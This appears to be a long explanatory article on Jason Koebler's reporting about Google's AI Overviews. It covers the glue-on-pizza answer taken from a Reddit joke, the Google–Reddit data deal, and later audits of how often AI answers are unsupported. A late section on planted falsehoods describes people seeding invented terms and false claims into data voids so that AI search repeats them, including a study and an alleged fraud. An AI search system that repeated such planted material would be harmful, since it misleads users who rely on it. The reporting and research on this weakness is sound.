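# Jason Koebler's reporting on Google's AI Overviews, the Reddit data deal and errors in AI search

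## What did Jason Koebler report about Google's AI answers?

In May 2024, Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary search results for users in the United States. Eight days after the launch, a screenshot spread across social media of an AI Overview that recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The advice came from an eleven-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Google had reportedly agreed a few months earlier to pay Reddit $60 million a year for access to its posts. In an article for the news site 404 Media, the technology journalist Jason Koebler connected the joke to this deal and argued that Google was ruining its own search engine and the livelihoods of people who make websites.

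Koebler founded 404 Media in August 2023 with three colleagues from Motherboard, Vice's technology site: Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox and Emanuel Maiberg. He had spent ten years at Motherboard, four as a staff writer and six as editor-in-chief, according to 404 Media, and left that summer, a few months after Vice declared bankruptcy. The founders own 404 Media and pay themselves from subscriptions and advertising, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism* (2024). They cover hacking, surveillance, AI and consumer rights, publishing both long investigations and quick blog posts such as the glue article.

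### How web text gets into an AI answer

A search engine traditionally returned a list of links, and the reader decided which to open and what to believe. Google's AI Overviews put a few sentences of prose at the top of the page, with links to sources underneath. Advertisements and the list of links come further down. Google's large language model, Gemini, generates the prose piece by piece by calculating what text is likely to come next.

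Text on a website can influence an AI answer through training or retrieval. In training, before anyone uses the model, engineers run vast amounts of text through it and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions improve. The model retains statistical patterns, and one comment among billions usually has little effect on them. Retrieval happens when somebody types a query. Software finds existing pages that seem to match and passes their text to the trained model, which summarises it. A single comment can have a large effect at this stage because it may be one of only a handful of texts the model receives. In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the retrieving programs as "real-time scrapers" that fetch web content, with citations, in response to a user's question.

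Reddit is an obvious source for such software. It consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where people post under pseudonyms and vote each other's comments up or down, and unpaid moderators enforce the rules. Fortune (2024) explained in its report on the Google deal that users mostly search for a forum and join its conversation. The deal covered both training AI models and improving Google Search. Old threads stay online for years, and many contain practical advice that exists nowhere else. Many also contain jokes, which a human reader recognises from the username, the replies and the tone of the forum.

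### The glue answer

On 22 May 2024, X user @heavenrend posted a screenshot of a Google search for "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to a transcription on Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes, the answer sensibly lists too much sauce and too much cheese as possible causes. It then suggests mixing cheese into the sauce, with the odd explanation that this moistens the cheese and dries out the sauce. It also recommends adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" for more "tackiness", followed by a reasonable tip about letting the pizza cool. Nothing in the wording distinguishes the glue from the other suggestions. The post received more than 106,000 likes in two days.

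The source was a comment by a Reddit user called fucksmith, who had recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue" into the sauce. Elmer's is an American brand of school glue. The comment promised "a little extra tackiness" and "a little unique flavor", and said any glue would work as long as it was non-toxic. The AI Overview repeated the quantity, the added tackiness and the advice to use non-toxic glue, but left out the flavour, which was the clearest sign that fucksmith was joking.

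Several people connected the answer to the Reddit comment before Koebler wrote about it. Peter Yang, another X user, posted the two together on 22 May and named fucksmith as the source; his post drew about 3.2 million views. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* reported that a Reddit user called LonelyWheel pointed out that Google had picked up the comment, and that others then filled the old thread with more strange answers from the new tool. It is unclear which of them noticed the match first, and Futurism credited only "internet sleuths".

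The larger outlets followed quickly. Fortune published Chris Morris's article, *Google's AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza* (2024), shortly after noon in New York on 23 May. On the same day, Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2024) paired the glue answer with another that recommended eating at least one small rock a day and seemed to come from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Koebler's article was out by 24 May. He did not present the error as his discovery, and wrote that the screenshots had already "gone repeatedly viral".

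Many of the most popular of those screenshots were fakes, as Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, pointed out in *Google's AI search setback*. But he was able to reproduce the advice about rocks himself, and Google acknowledged at the end of the month that the glue answer was real. A company spokesperson had at first attributed the mistakes to "generally very uncommon queries". Newton did not accept that explanation for the pizza question. He called it a straightforward use of a search engine and said the older version of Google had handled it without trouble.

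The answer closely followed a source, so it was also not a hallucination in the usual sense of a falsehood that a model produces without any source. That makes retrieval the natural explanation, but much of the discussion at the time was about training. One Redditor enjoyed living in an age of "AI being trained on shitposts from 11 years ago" (a shitpost is a deliberately silly or worthless post). Digital Trends mentioned Google's deal to train its models on Reddit content and wrote that it was "not hard to connect the dots". Retrieval and training are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the deal seem more clearly to blame than it may have been.

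### Koebler's article

The headline began *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* and ended with the advice about glue. The piece is a short, angry and partly satirical commentary. Koebler worked from public material (viral screenshots, a Reddit comment and a deal the press had covered in February), with no leaked documents or sources inside either company. The Daily Dot's brief news story involved more conventional reporting, since its reporter put questions to both Google and fucksmith, who did not reply. Koebler contributed an interpretation, and his claims are best considered one at a time because his sentences closely mix reported fact and opinion.

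Koebler opened by writing that the glue-on-pizza answer was teaching everyone "exactly what Google is paying Reddit $60 million annually for". The press had reported the payment, and the answer matched a real comment by the Reddit user Fucksmith. The link between the payment and the answer is Koebler's own, and it is more a joke than an argument. The comment had been on a public web page for eleven years, so Google could have obtained it without the deal. To hold the deal responsible, one would have to show that Google obtained the comment through its paid access or gave Reddit more prominence because of the contract. Koebler's line is very effective satire, but it shows neither.

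Koebler wrote that Google's AI is "not a magical fountain of new knowledge" but "reassembled content from things humans posted in the past". This is almost literally true of the glue answer, as comparing the two texts shows. As a general account of AI Overviews it is an opinion, though others shared it. Newton wrote that the model "simply summarizes and regurgitates what it finds on the web". Other errors from the same week fit this description less well. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell posted an answer stating that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama. The answer linked to an academic text titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" The model seems to have turned the question in the title into a false statement that the page did not contain, which is a different fault from repeating a joke, and arguably a worse one.

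Koebler firmly blamed Google's AI. When Google and Reddit announced their agreement, people had joked that Reddit's shitposts would make the AI stupider, or "poison" it. Koebler wrote that this had now happened, and called it an indictment of Google's AI, "not of Reddit or of the internet's shitposters". This moral judgement is fairly well founded in fucksmith's case. A person joking with other forum users in about 2013 could not have known that a search engine would one day present the joke as cooking advice, whereas Google chose to build the product and put it at the top of the page. "Poisoned" is misleading if it suggests sabotage. The Daily Dot reported that Redditors discussed feeding fake posts to Google's AI after the deal became public in February 2024, but fucksmith had posted the comment a decade earlier.

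The article is much more critical of Reddit as a company in a later passage, which Boing Boing quoted under Koebler's name. Koebler wrote that Reddit began charging in 2023 for its API, which outside software uses to retrieve posts and comments. By his account, Reddit said it did so because AI companies were taking its content in bulk, raising its server costs and profiting from material that Reddit wanted to profit from itself. The charges broke independent Reddit apps and many of the tools that volunteer moderators relied on. Weeks of protest followed, until Reddit threatened the subreddits that were taking part. The company then made its deal with Google and went public, while its users and moderators, "of course, get nothing".

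Most of this is reported history. Fortune also described moderators blacking out much of the site for days over the new charges. Koebler's phrase for how the protests ended, "crushed dissent", is a characterisation. "Get nothing" is a factual claim about who receives the licensing money, but it also implies a complaint about fairness, that people wrote the posts and moderators kept the forums usable without pay, and the company sold the result. That complaint would stand even if every AI Overview were correct. If Reddit took control of its users' posts over their protests and then sold access to Google, it is hard to see why Koebler doesn't blame Reddit too. Perhaps by "Reddit" he meant the community in one place and the corporation in the other.

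Koebler's broadest claim was that AI search harms people who make websites. He wrote of the "complete destruction of Google Search" and accused the company of "casually destroying the livelihoods of people who work for or make websites". In May 2024 this was opinion and forecast. AI Overviews had been open to the American public for less than two weeks, too short a time for anyone to have measured their effect on traffic to other sites. The glue answer is also weak evidence for the claim, since a summary that people laugh at is unlikely to keep them from clicking on a recipe. A good summary is a greater danger to the recipe site. Newton saw this more clearly a few days later, when he wrote that he expected Google's answers to improve and argued that even then they would give people "ever fewer reasons to step outside Google's walled garden".

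Koebler also had a stake in the question. 404 Media depends on readers finding its work and paying for it, and early in 2024 it began requiring an email address to read most of its articles. The founders listed "AI stealing our work" among their reasons in *We Need Your Email Address*. That January they had reported finding AI-written rewrites of their stories on spam sites, some of them ranked above the originals in Google Search. A notice at the top of the glue article describes 404 Media as a site that regularly reports on how AI is "destroying internet discoverability". This doesn't make him wrong, but it explains some of the anger, and he was one of the website owners whose livelihoods he wrote about.

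Other writers treated the article as commentary too. The blog Pixel Envy quoted the article's opening alongside the work of Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider journalist who had responded to the same news by making a pizza with glue in it.

### The podcast

Koebler returned to the subject on 29 May 2024 in an episode of the 404 Media podcast called *Google Somehow Got Even More Shit*, which followed up an earlier episode on the decline of Google's search engine. According to 404 Media's notes, he explained "the supply chain of data", and especially how the data comes from Reddit posts. Maiberg covered a study by Google researchers on AI-made disinformation in another segment.

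"Supply chain" is a useful name for the process the article had already described, in which people write posts for free, volunteers moderate the forums, Reddit sells access, and Google's model turns the posts into answers. Two years later, in the June 2026 podcast episode *Google Employees Meme About How Bad Their AI Is*, Koebler explained how companies were using Reddit to manipulate AI search results, as Fucksmith had done by accident.

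## Why did Google repeat a joke, and how reliable are its AI answers now?

When Google explained the glue answer, it did not list the pages its software had retrieved, so the early steps of the error are partly inference. Fucksmith's comment matched the query "cheese not sticking to pizza" well because it replied to a user with the same complaint and had the form of a real cooking tip, with an ingredient, a quantity and a reason. A joke about pizza cheese is as relevant to the query as a recipe. Gemini probably received the comment along with ordinary cooking advice, since the answer's other suggestions were mostly sensible, and condensed it all into one list in the same tone.

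The AI Overview left out the username and the thread, which would have warned a reader on Reddit. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI search generally. An AI answer hides warning signs that people can see on an ordinary results page, such as an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source among them.

The usual remedy for invented answers is to make the model keep to the pages it has retrieved. That would not have prevented the advice to use glue, because the advice was on the page. A more faithful summary might have kept fucksmith's remark about the flavour, which would have helped a few more readers recognise the joke.

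### Google's explanation

On 30 May 2024, eight days after the screenshot appeared, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, published an explanation on the company's blog. She wrote that AI Overviews work with Google's ranking systems and do not simply generate text from training data. She said they generally don't "hallucinate" and usually go wrong because the software misreads the query, misses a nuance of language on a page, or has little good material to use.

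The shortage of good material is often called a data void. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for searches that turn up few or no results, and *Data Voids*, by Golebiewski and boyd, describes how manipulators exploit them. Reid's example was the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google this before the screenshots went viral, and hardly any web page discussed it seriously. But a geological software company had republished The Onion's satirical article on its own site, and the AI Overview linked to that copy. This explanation is convincing. Republishing the article also removed another cue, because most people who visit The Onion know that it is satire, while the same text on a geology company's website looks like expert advice.

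The explanation fits the pizza question much less well, since plenty of people have written seriously about pizza. Reid did not claim that it fit. She blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", which she said are often a good source of first-hand information. She was right that the answer came from a forum, where a user called fucksmith had posted it, but she did not explain why the software failed to recognise it as a joke.

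Reid also complained of "a very large number" of faked screenshots, including some that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. She wrote that Google had never shown those answers. Platformer had already reported such fakes, so the complaint was fair, but it doesn't apply to the glue and rocks answers.

The post's only error statistic covers content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than "one in every 7 million unique queries" that produced an AI Overview. A violation here means an answer that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against Google's rules. The figure doesn't measure how often AI Overviews are wrong, because an Overview could give the wrong year for a battle without breaking any of those rules. Reid did not say whether the glue answer counted as a violation.

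### Koebler's reply

Koebler answered the next day in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, a column where the site's journalists discuss their recent stories. He called Reid's post "damage control" and wrote that it "blames users and the media for using Google in the wrong ways". He also complained of "huge claims that are not backed up with any information".

The last complaint is the best supported. Reid wrote that people were more satisfied with search results that included AI Overviews, but she gave no figure. She also wrote that AI Overviews were about as accurate in tests as featured snippets, the short passages Google copies from web pages and displays above its links. She gave no accuracy rate for either feature and did not describe the tests, so nobody outside Google could check the comparison.

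Later research makes the comparison less reassuring. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When both features appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases. Reid could still have been right in 2024, because two equally accurate features can disagree, but equal accuracy doesn't help a parent decide which of two conflicting answers to trust.

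Koebler's charge about blame is only partly fair. Reid mentioned "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and called the searches behind the real errors generally uncommon. This shifts some responsibility to users and describes the pizza query poorly. But she also acknowledged that inaccurate answers "certainly did show up" and that Google needed to improve, and she did not criticise news organisations. The post was obviously "damage control", but it also usefully explained the rocks error and listed changes.

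### The fixes of 2024

Google made more than a dozen technical changes, according to Reid. The company improved its detection of nonsensical queries, so that fewer would produce an AI Overview, and limited the use of satire and humour. It also restricted user-generated content, such as forum comments, in answers where that content could offer misleading advice. These measures address the cause of the glue answer more directly than a general effort against hallucination would have.

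They did not work at once. In June 2024 the developer Colin McMillen noticed that a search for "how much glue to add to pizza" still produced a recommendation, as 9to5Google reported. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, noted that the answer now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake, and compared the effect to a feedback loop. This time the query did fall into a data void, because almost nobody had written seriously about the right amount of glue for a pizza, while journalists had just repeated fucksmith's figure on well-known websites. A featured snippet used the same information. Google soon stopped showing an AI Overview for the query.

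Reddit became a less common source that summer. The marketing firm BrightEdge measured a fall of about 86% in Reddit citations and nearly 100% in citations of Quora, a question-and-answer site, according to Tom's Guide's *Google continues to backpedal away from AI Overviews*. These numbers are rough, and Google disputed BrightEdge's separate estimate of how often AI Overviews appeared, saying the firm's queries were not representative.

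Other kinds of error continued. In May 2026, Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that when people looked up words such as "disregard" and "ignore", the AI Overview treated the word as an instruction instead of defining it. Google admitted that the feature was misinterpreting some queries and promised a fix.

### Was the glue answer typical?

Viral screenshots cannot show how often AI Overviews are wrong, because people share the funniest failures and ignore the correct answers. Two audits from 2026 used larger samples and compared the claims in AI Overviews with the pages cited for them.

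Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%), but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into separate factual claims and check 98,020 of these against the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts from the model.

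The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

The true rate may be lower. The researchers did not read cited pages on Reddit, YouTube and other social sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers saved them. The sample also does not represent everyday searches. About half of the queries were about sport, and only 71 of the Overviews were about food and drink.

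Even a modest rate of unsupported claims adds up over a whole answer. If 11% of claims are unsupported, and one unsupported claim makes another no more or less likely, the chance that every claim in a six-claim answer is supported is 0.89⁶, or about 50%. That leaves about a 50% chance of at least one unsupported claim. At the lower rate of 5.3%, that chance is about 28%.

The errors are probably not independent. The average Overview in the audit contained 12.9 claims. If errors were independent, only about 22% of Overviews of that length would be fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of the audited Overviews were. Some of the gap arises because Overviews vary in length, but unsupported claims also seem to cluster in particular answers. In 205 Overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

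A claim may be true even if the linked page doesn't mention it, and a nonsensical claim may pass a test of this kind because the page supports it. The glue advice would have passed, since fucksmith's comment fully supported it.

Oumi, an AI start-up, tested accuracy more directly for the New York Times by running 4,326 searches based on a standard set of factual questions. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, Search Engine Land reported. But correct answers also became harder to check, as the share that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period, according to The Decoder. Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reported.

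### Medical questions

The results were considerably worse for medicine. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with a physician-written marking scheme for each question. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that the researchers could check against a citation, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

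This is far from the 94.8% support that Xu and colleagues found in their health category. The questions probably account for much of the difference. HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described complicated cases, whereas Xu and colleagues used popular searches and obtained only 74 health Overviews. The teams also used different software to judge support.

For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians' marking schemes listed at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that a good answer should avoid. Agnoli and colleagues used a language model to check for these claims and found them in 22.2% of those Overviews. That figure covers only questions where a physician had anticipated a particular mistake, so it is not an error rate for all medical Overviews. In a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of 861 Overviews passed, but the check was lenient, and some that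 passed also contained a claim the physicians had warned against. The product did better in emergencies, where 94.9% of the relevant answers referred people to care with appropriate urgency.

### What the audits mean for Koebler's argument

Several of these findings support Koebler's reporting. Reid had written that AI Overviews were built to show only information "backed up by top web results", but many claims had no backing in the cited pages. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. On medical questions, the Overviews cited fewer than half of the top five results. The harmful medical claims are also much more serious than the glue advice, because a worried patient is less likely to notice the mistake than someone making pizza.

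Other findings show that by 2026 the AI's sources were not selected indiscriminately, although Koebler's glue article for 404 Media had described its material as "indiscriminately scraped from the internet". Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, and the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the first-page results. Social media and other user-generated sites provided about half of the first-page links but 14.2% of the citations, including 0.87% from Reddit. The cited domains that were missing from the first page were, if anything, slightly more credible than the rest.

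That advantage depends on including the lower results, which fewer people read. The first three links were slightly more credible on average than the sites the Overviews cited. Agnoli and colleagues also found that the cited medical pages did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six quality measures. The Overviews seem to cite better sources than the average link on the page, but no better than the links people would probably have clicked.

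The medical audit also complicates Koebler's description of AI answers as reassembled human posts. An Overview's accuracy had no relationship to how well its citations supported it, and Overviews without citations scored about as well as the others. Gemini may write much of the answer from what it learned in training, with the software finding suitable links afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues could not establish whether this happens. If it does, the glue answer was unusual, because it followed one retrieved comment almost word for word. The more common fault in 2026 was a plausible statement that the linked pages did not contain.

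### Planted falsehoods

Fucksmith did not intend to fool a search engine, but Koebler's colleague Maiberg (2025) argued in *Google’s AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* that people might be able to exploit the same weakness on purpose. He reported on Eduardo Valdés-Hevia, a horror artist who invents scientific-sounding theories to accompany his images. In one of these theories, the human nervous system is a parasite that took over the body of an early ancestor. When someone who had seen the work searched for the theory's name, an AI Overview presented the theory as real.

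Valdés-Hevia then tried other inventions on purpose. Within hours, an AI Overview was describing "AI Engorgement", a fictional fault in AI models, as a real phenomenon, and it was still doing so when Maiberg's article appeared in July 2025. Another answer confused guinea worm disease, which is real, with a uterine parasite the artist had invented. Google did better with the "Seraphim Shark", which its AI Overview at first presented as real and later called likely fictional. A newly invented term is a data void by definition, because nobody has had reason to write that the thing does not exist.

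Guerra and colleagues tested this weakness more systematically in ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro, a model from the AI search company Perplexity. Material they planted appeared in 31% of answers across 56 topics with little coverage. Only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited it carried a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. They did not test AI Overviews, so the percentages may not apply to Google Search.

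False answers of this kind allegedly helped to deceive victims in a 2026 criminal case. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported FBI allegations that an Oregon man surnamed Love had posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. He and an accomplice allegedly took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. According to a court document, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". He had also reportedly posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

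These women checked the story for themselves, as people usually recommend. The search may have misled them because no reliable website has a page stating that a particular man does not play for the 49ers. The charges remain allegations, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon (2026) stressed that a defendant is presumed innocent. AI Overviews could have been only part of the alleged deception, which also relied on social media and in-person meetings. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors date its start to February 2022, more than two years before Google launched the feature.

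## What was Google paying Reddit for, and did the deal cause the error?

The $60 million in Koebler's headline is a leaked figure that neither company announced. It comes from a February 2024 Reuters report, *Exclusive-Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google, sources say*. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google would train AI models on Reddit's content, but only one of them gave a price, "about $60 million per year". Later reports often repeated that price as fact.

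Reddit disclosed a larger number that month in its filing for a stock market listing. 404 Media covered the filing under the headline "We Are in the Early Stages of Monetizing Our User Base" and reported that Reddit had signed data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. This sum covers more than Google's contract, since the filing refers to "third parties". If the Reuters source was right that Google was paying $60 million a year, three years of payments would total $180 million, so at least $23 million had to come from other customers.

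### What Google received

Google announced in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it now had structured, real-time access to Reddit's content through the Data API. It wrote that this would provide "fresher information" and extra signals to help it understand Reddit's content and "display, train on, and otherwise use it". It also promised "more content-forward displays of Reddit information" in its products. In return, Reddit would receive money and use Google's AI tools to improve its site search.

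The press, including Reuters, mostly described the deal as one for AI training, but Google stressed search in its announcement. It wrote that people increasingly used Google to find product recommendations and travel advice on Reddit. A month before the glue answer, in an April 2024 article excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, Koebler wrote that people frustrated with Google had for years added "Reddit" to their searches, so often that Google acknowledged the habit in the announcement. He also reported that some services were already planting AI-written posts in Reddit threads.

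A person familiar with the agreement told CBS News that when users delete something from Reddit, Google has to delete it too (*Google strikes $60 million deal with Reddit*). Fucksmith could presumably have withdrawn the pizza joke by deleting it from Reddit.

### The road to the deal

Koebler presented the 2023 API charges, which led moderators to protest, as the first step towards this contract. His account makes commercial sense, because Reddit would have struggled to sell data that companies could get for free. In its article on the filing, 404 Media similarly argued that many of Reddit's changes in the year before the listing were about controlling the site and making money from user data.

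This is compatible with Reddit's stated reason for the charges, which was that AI companies were profiting from its content. A company that objects to that may well want to sell the data itself. But the order of events doesn't show that Reddit had Google in mind as a customer in 2023, or that Google had any part in the decision to charge.

### Did the deal cause the glue answer?

The deal could have caused the error if Google got fucksmith's comment through its paid access to Reddit, or if the deal led Google to favour Reddit as a source.

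The first argument for paid access is that, according to the announcement, the deal covers display as well as training, so an AI Overview that repeats a Reddit comment is the kind of use Google was paying for. Google may also have collected old threads through the API along with new ones.

But Google didn't need the API to find a comment on a public page. Its crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages for the search engine, could read it there. Google wrote that the deal did not change its use of "publicly available, crawlable content" for indexing, training or display. The API's main advantages were speed and structure, and speed matters little for a joke from about 2013. Even if the software used a licensed copy, the words would have been the same as on the public page.

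The announcement suggests a better criticism of the deal than the one in Koebler's headline. Google had said that the API's signals would help it use Reddit content "in the most accurate and relevant ways". Three months later, it presented a joke by a user called fucksmith as cooking advice. Either Google did not use the signals for that answer, or they were not good enough to catch an obvious joke.

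Google was giving Reddit more prominence by May 2024. *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) reported that a change to Google's rankings in favour of forums nearly tripled Reddit's readership, from 132 million visitors in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024. The change made forum comments more likely to appear near the top of search results, and perhaps more likely to reach Gemini.

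This growth doesn't fit Koebler's argument well, though, because it began about six months before the companies announced the deal, and the change also benefited Quora. Google may have both promoted forums and paid Reddit because its users wanted to read forums. CJR attributed Reddit's greater visibility to its AI deals and noted that AI Overviews cited Reddit more than any other domain. But that count, by the analytics firm Profound, starts in August 2024, too late to help explain an error from May.

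The answer about eating rocks came from a geological software company's website, and nobody has reported that Google paid that company for its data. So Google's software could evidently present a joke as advice even without a licensing deal.

The glue answer could easily have happened without the deal, and no public evidence shows that licensed data produced it. Google's internal records might show which copy of the comment the software used, but Google has not released them. Koebler's headline works better as a comment on what Google values than as an explanation of the error, because the company was willing to pay tens of millions of dollars a year for conversations between people and then showed one of them without its context.

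### Who should get the money?

Koebler also complained that Reddit had sold the unpaid work of its users and moderators, who "get nothing". Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft prospectus from February 2024, opens with a letter in which Steve Huffman, the company's cofounder and chief executive, credits the users: "We did not create these communities. Reddit's users did." He compares Reddit to a city and says the company maintains the common infrastructure. He also calls the archive of users' conversations "an invaluable dataset" for search, AI training and research.

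According to the prospectus, Reddit set aside shares that eligible users and moderators could buy at the initial offering price, and reserved about 1% of its common stock to fund community programmes. Reddit's Contributor Program lets users reward each other with money, and Huffman wrote that artists had earned millions from avatars sold on the site.

None of this is a share of the licensing income. People who bought the stock risked their own savings, and the Contributor Program passes on money from other users. The 1% of stock comes closest to compensation, but it was for programmes rather than the people whose posts Google wanted. Koebler's "nothing" is fair about the licensing money, but an exaggeration if it means Reddit offered its users no financial benefit at all.

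A fair payment is also unclear. Reddit had an average of 73.1 million daily visitors in late 2023, and splitting $60 million a year equally among them would have given each about 82 cents a year. Most people who answer a stranger's question about pizza presumably don't expect a fee, and they get a free forum in return. The moderators have a stronger claim, because there are far fewer of them and they do regular work that Reddit would otherwise have to pay for.

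### Closing Reddit to other search engines

The deal has had clearer consequences for the rest of the web than the glue answer did. From about 25 June 2024, Reddit's robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may visit, barred all crawlers from the whole site. A month later, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now*, apparently by one of Koebler's colleagues, reported that searches of Reddit on Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant returned nothing from the previous week, although older posts still appeared. Colin Hayhurst, Mojeek's chief executive, told 404 Media that Reddit was "killing everything for search but Google". Kagi, a paid search engine, still worked because it buys part of its index from Google.

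According to the headline, the AI deal was the cause, and the evidence for that is better than in the case of the glue. The programmer Simon Willison called the connection likely but unconfirmed. Willison (2024) pointed out that one of Google's testing tools seemed to receive a different version of the file from the one everyone else saw. Reddit had blocked crawlers in general but still let in Google, which was paying it.

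CJR reported that Reddit made a deal with OpenAI a few months after Google's, for an estimated $70 million a year. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, alleging that Anthropic had scraped the site more than 100,000 times after claiming to have stopped. By August Reddit had also blocked the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old copies of web pages, from saving most of its site, so that AI firms could not take posts from there. The block also affects historians and anyone else who wants to see what a thread used to contain.

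### Will Reddit renew?

On 21 July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit executives were reassessing the value of supplying content to Google, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. USA Today, Politico, The Economist, People Inc. and Reuters were also reconsidering their relationships with Google. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI, and that its executives wanted a price based on usage instead of a flat fee. Quartz (2026) added that the 2024 agreement was close to ending and that the companies were discussing a renewal.

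The fee is now a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). At $60 million a year, Google's payments would come to $15 million a quarter, or about 1.7% of Reddit's revenue for that quarter. Visitors matter more, because Reddit makes most of its money by showing them ads. An AI Overview that answers a question with Reddit's posts may leave the user with no reason to visit.

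Huffman made this complaint to investors on 30 July. "People don't want a summary of Reddit. They want Reddit," he said, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Reddit Inc Earnings Call* (2026). The line was part of a general pitch about AI and human conversation. When asked about Google, he said AI Overviews had "yet to make a similar level of positive impact" for Reddit and other sites, and that "we're still looking for that win-win", PPC Land reported.

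This is close to what Koebler had argued two years earlier, when he complained that Google's users were getting "regurgitated Reddit posts". Huffman is an odd ally, though, because his company sold Google the posts. Reddit also summarises its own users' conversations with a search tool called Reddit Answers, which runs on Google's Gemini. Huffman seems to object mainly to summaries that keep people on another company's site.

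Investors still wanted the licensing money. Reddit's shares had fallen about 9% after the *Journal*'s report, and they fell another 21% on 31 July, the day after the company reported its results without announcing a new AI deal. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Huffman declined to comment on the status of any agreement. Reddit's executives wanted payment, but they also wanted chatbots to credit the site and send people to it.

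On 29 October Huffman outlined a plan to require users to sign in to see most of Reddit's content. He blamed Google's AI search features for a drop in visits, according to Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026), and said that referrals from search engines had fallen by more than a million on average each week that month. He singled out AI Mode, the chatbot-style search page that Google introduced in 2025, which he said "does not drive traffic", according to Southern's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (2026). Reddit also wants to keep out AI scrapers and, according to Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026), expects logins to improve its ad targeting.

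Neither company appears to have announced since then that the deal has been renewed or ended. If Reddit puts most of its posts behind a login, Google may no longer be able to find new comments on open pages, and would need Reddit's permission to use them. If an AI answer then repeated a new Reddit joke, Google would probably have got the joke through a contract, as Koebler implied it did with the glue answer.

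## Is AI search destroying the open web, as Koebler argues?

Huffman's complaint that people want Reddit and not a summary of it is a narrow version of an argument Koebler has made about the whole open web since May 2024. The open web means sites that anyone can publish, link to and visit without going through one company's product. Koebler has not set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this. Websites depend on visits, and AI Overviews reduce those visits by answering people's questions on Google's own page. The people who run the websites then stop producing the material that the AI answers depend on.

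In the glue article, Koebler accused Google of destroying livelihoods. He explained more of his reasoning a week later in "Behind the Blog", the 404 Media column in which he answered Liz Reid. He wrote that AI Overviews would "make finding actual websites a lot harder" and that Google had designed them to keep people on its platform longer. He also noted that changes to Google's ranking algorithm had already hurt many small sites.

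By July 2025, Koebler had moved from predicting losses to describing them. In 404 Media's *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real*, he wrote that Google traffic had "begun to dry up", and blamed both Google's AI answers and AI-written spam. He reported that in almost two years, Google had sent 404 Media, his own site, roughly 3 million visitors, while ChatGPT had produced 1,600 pageviews and one paid subscription.

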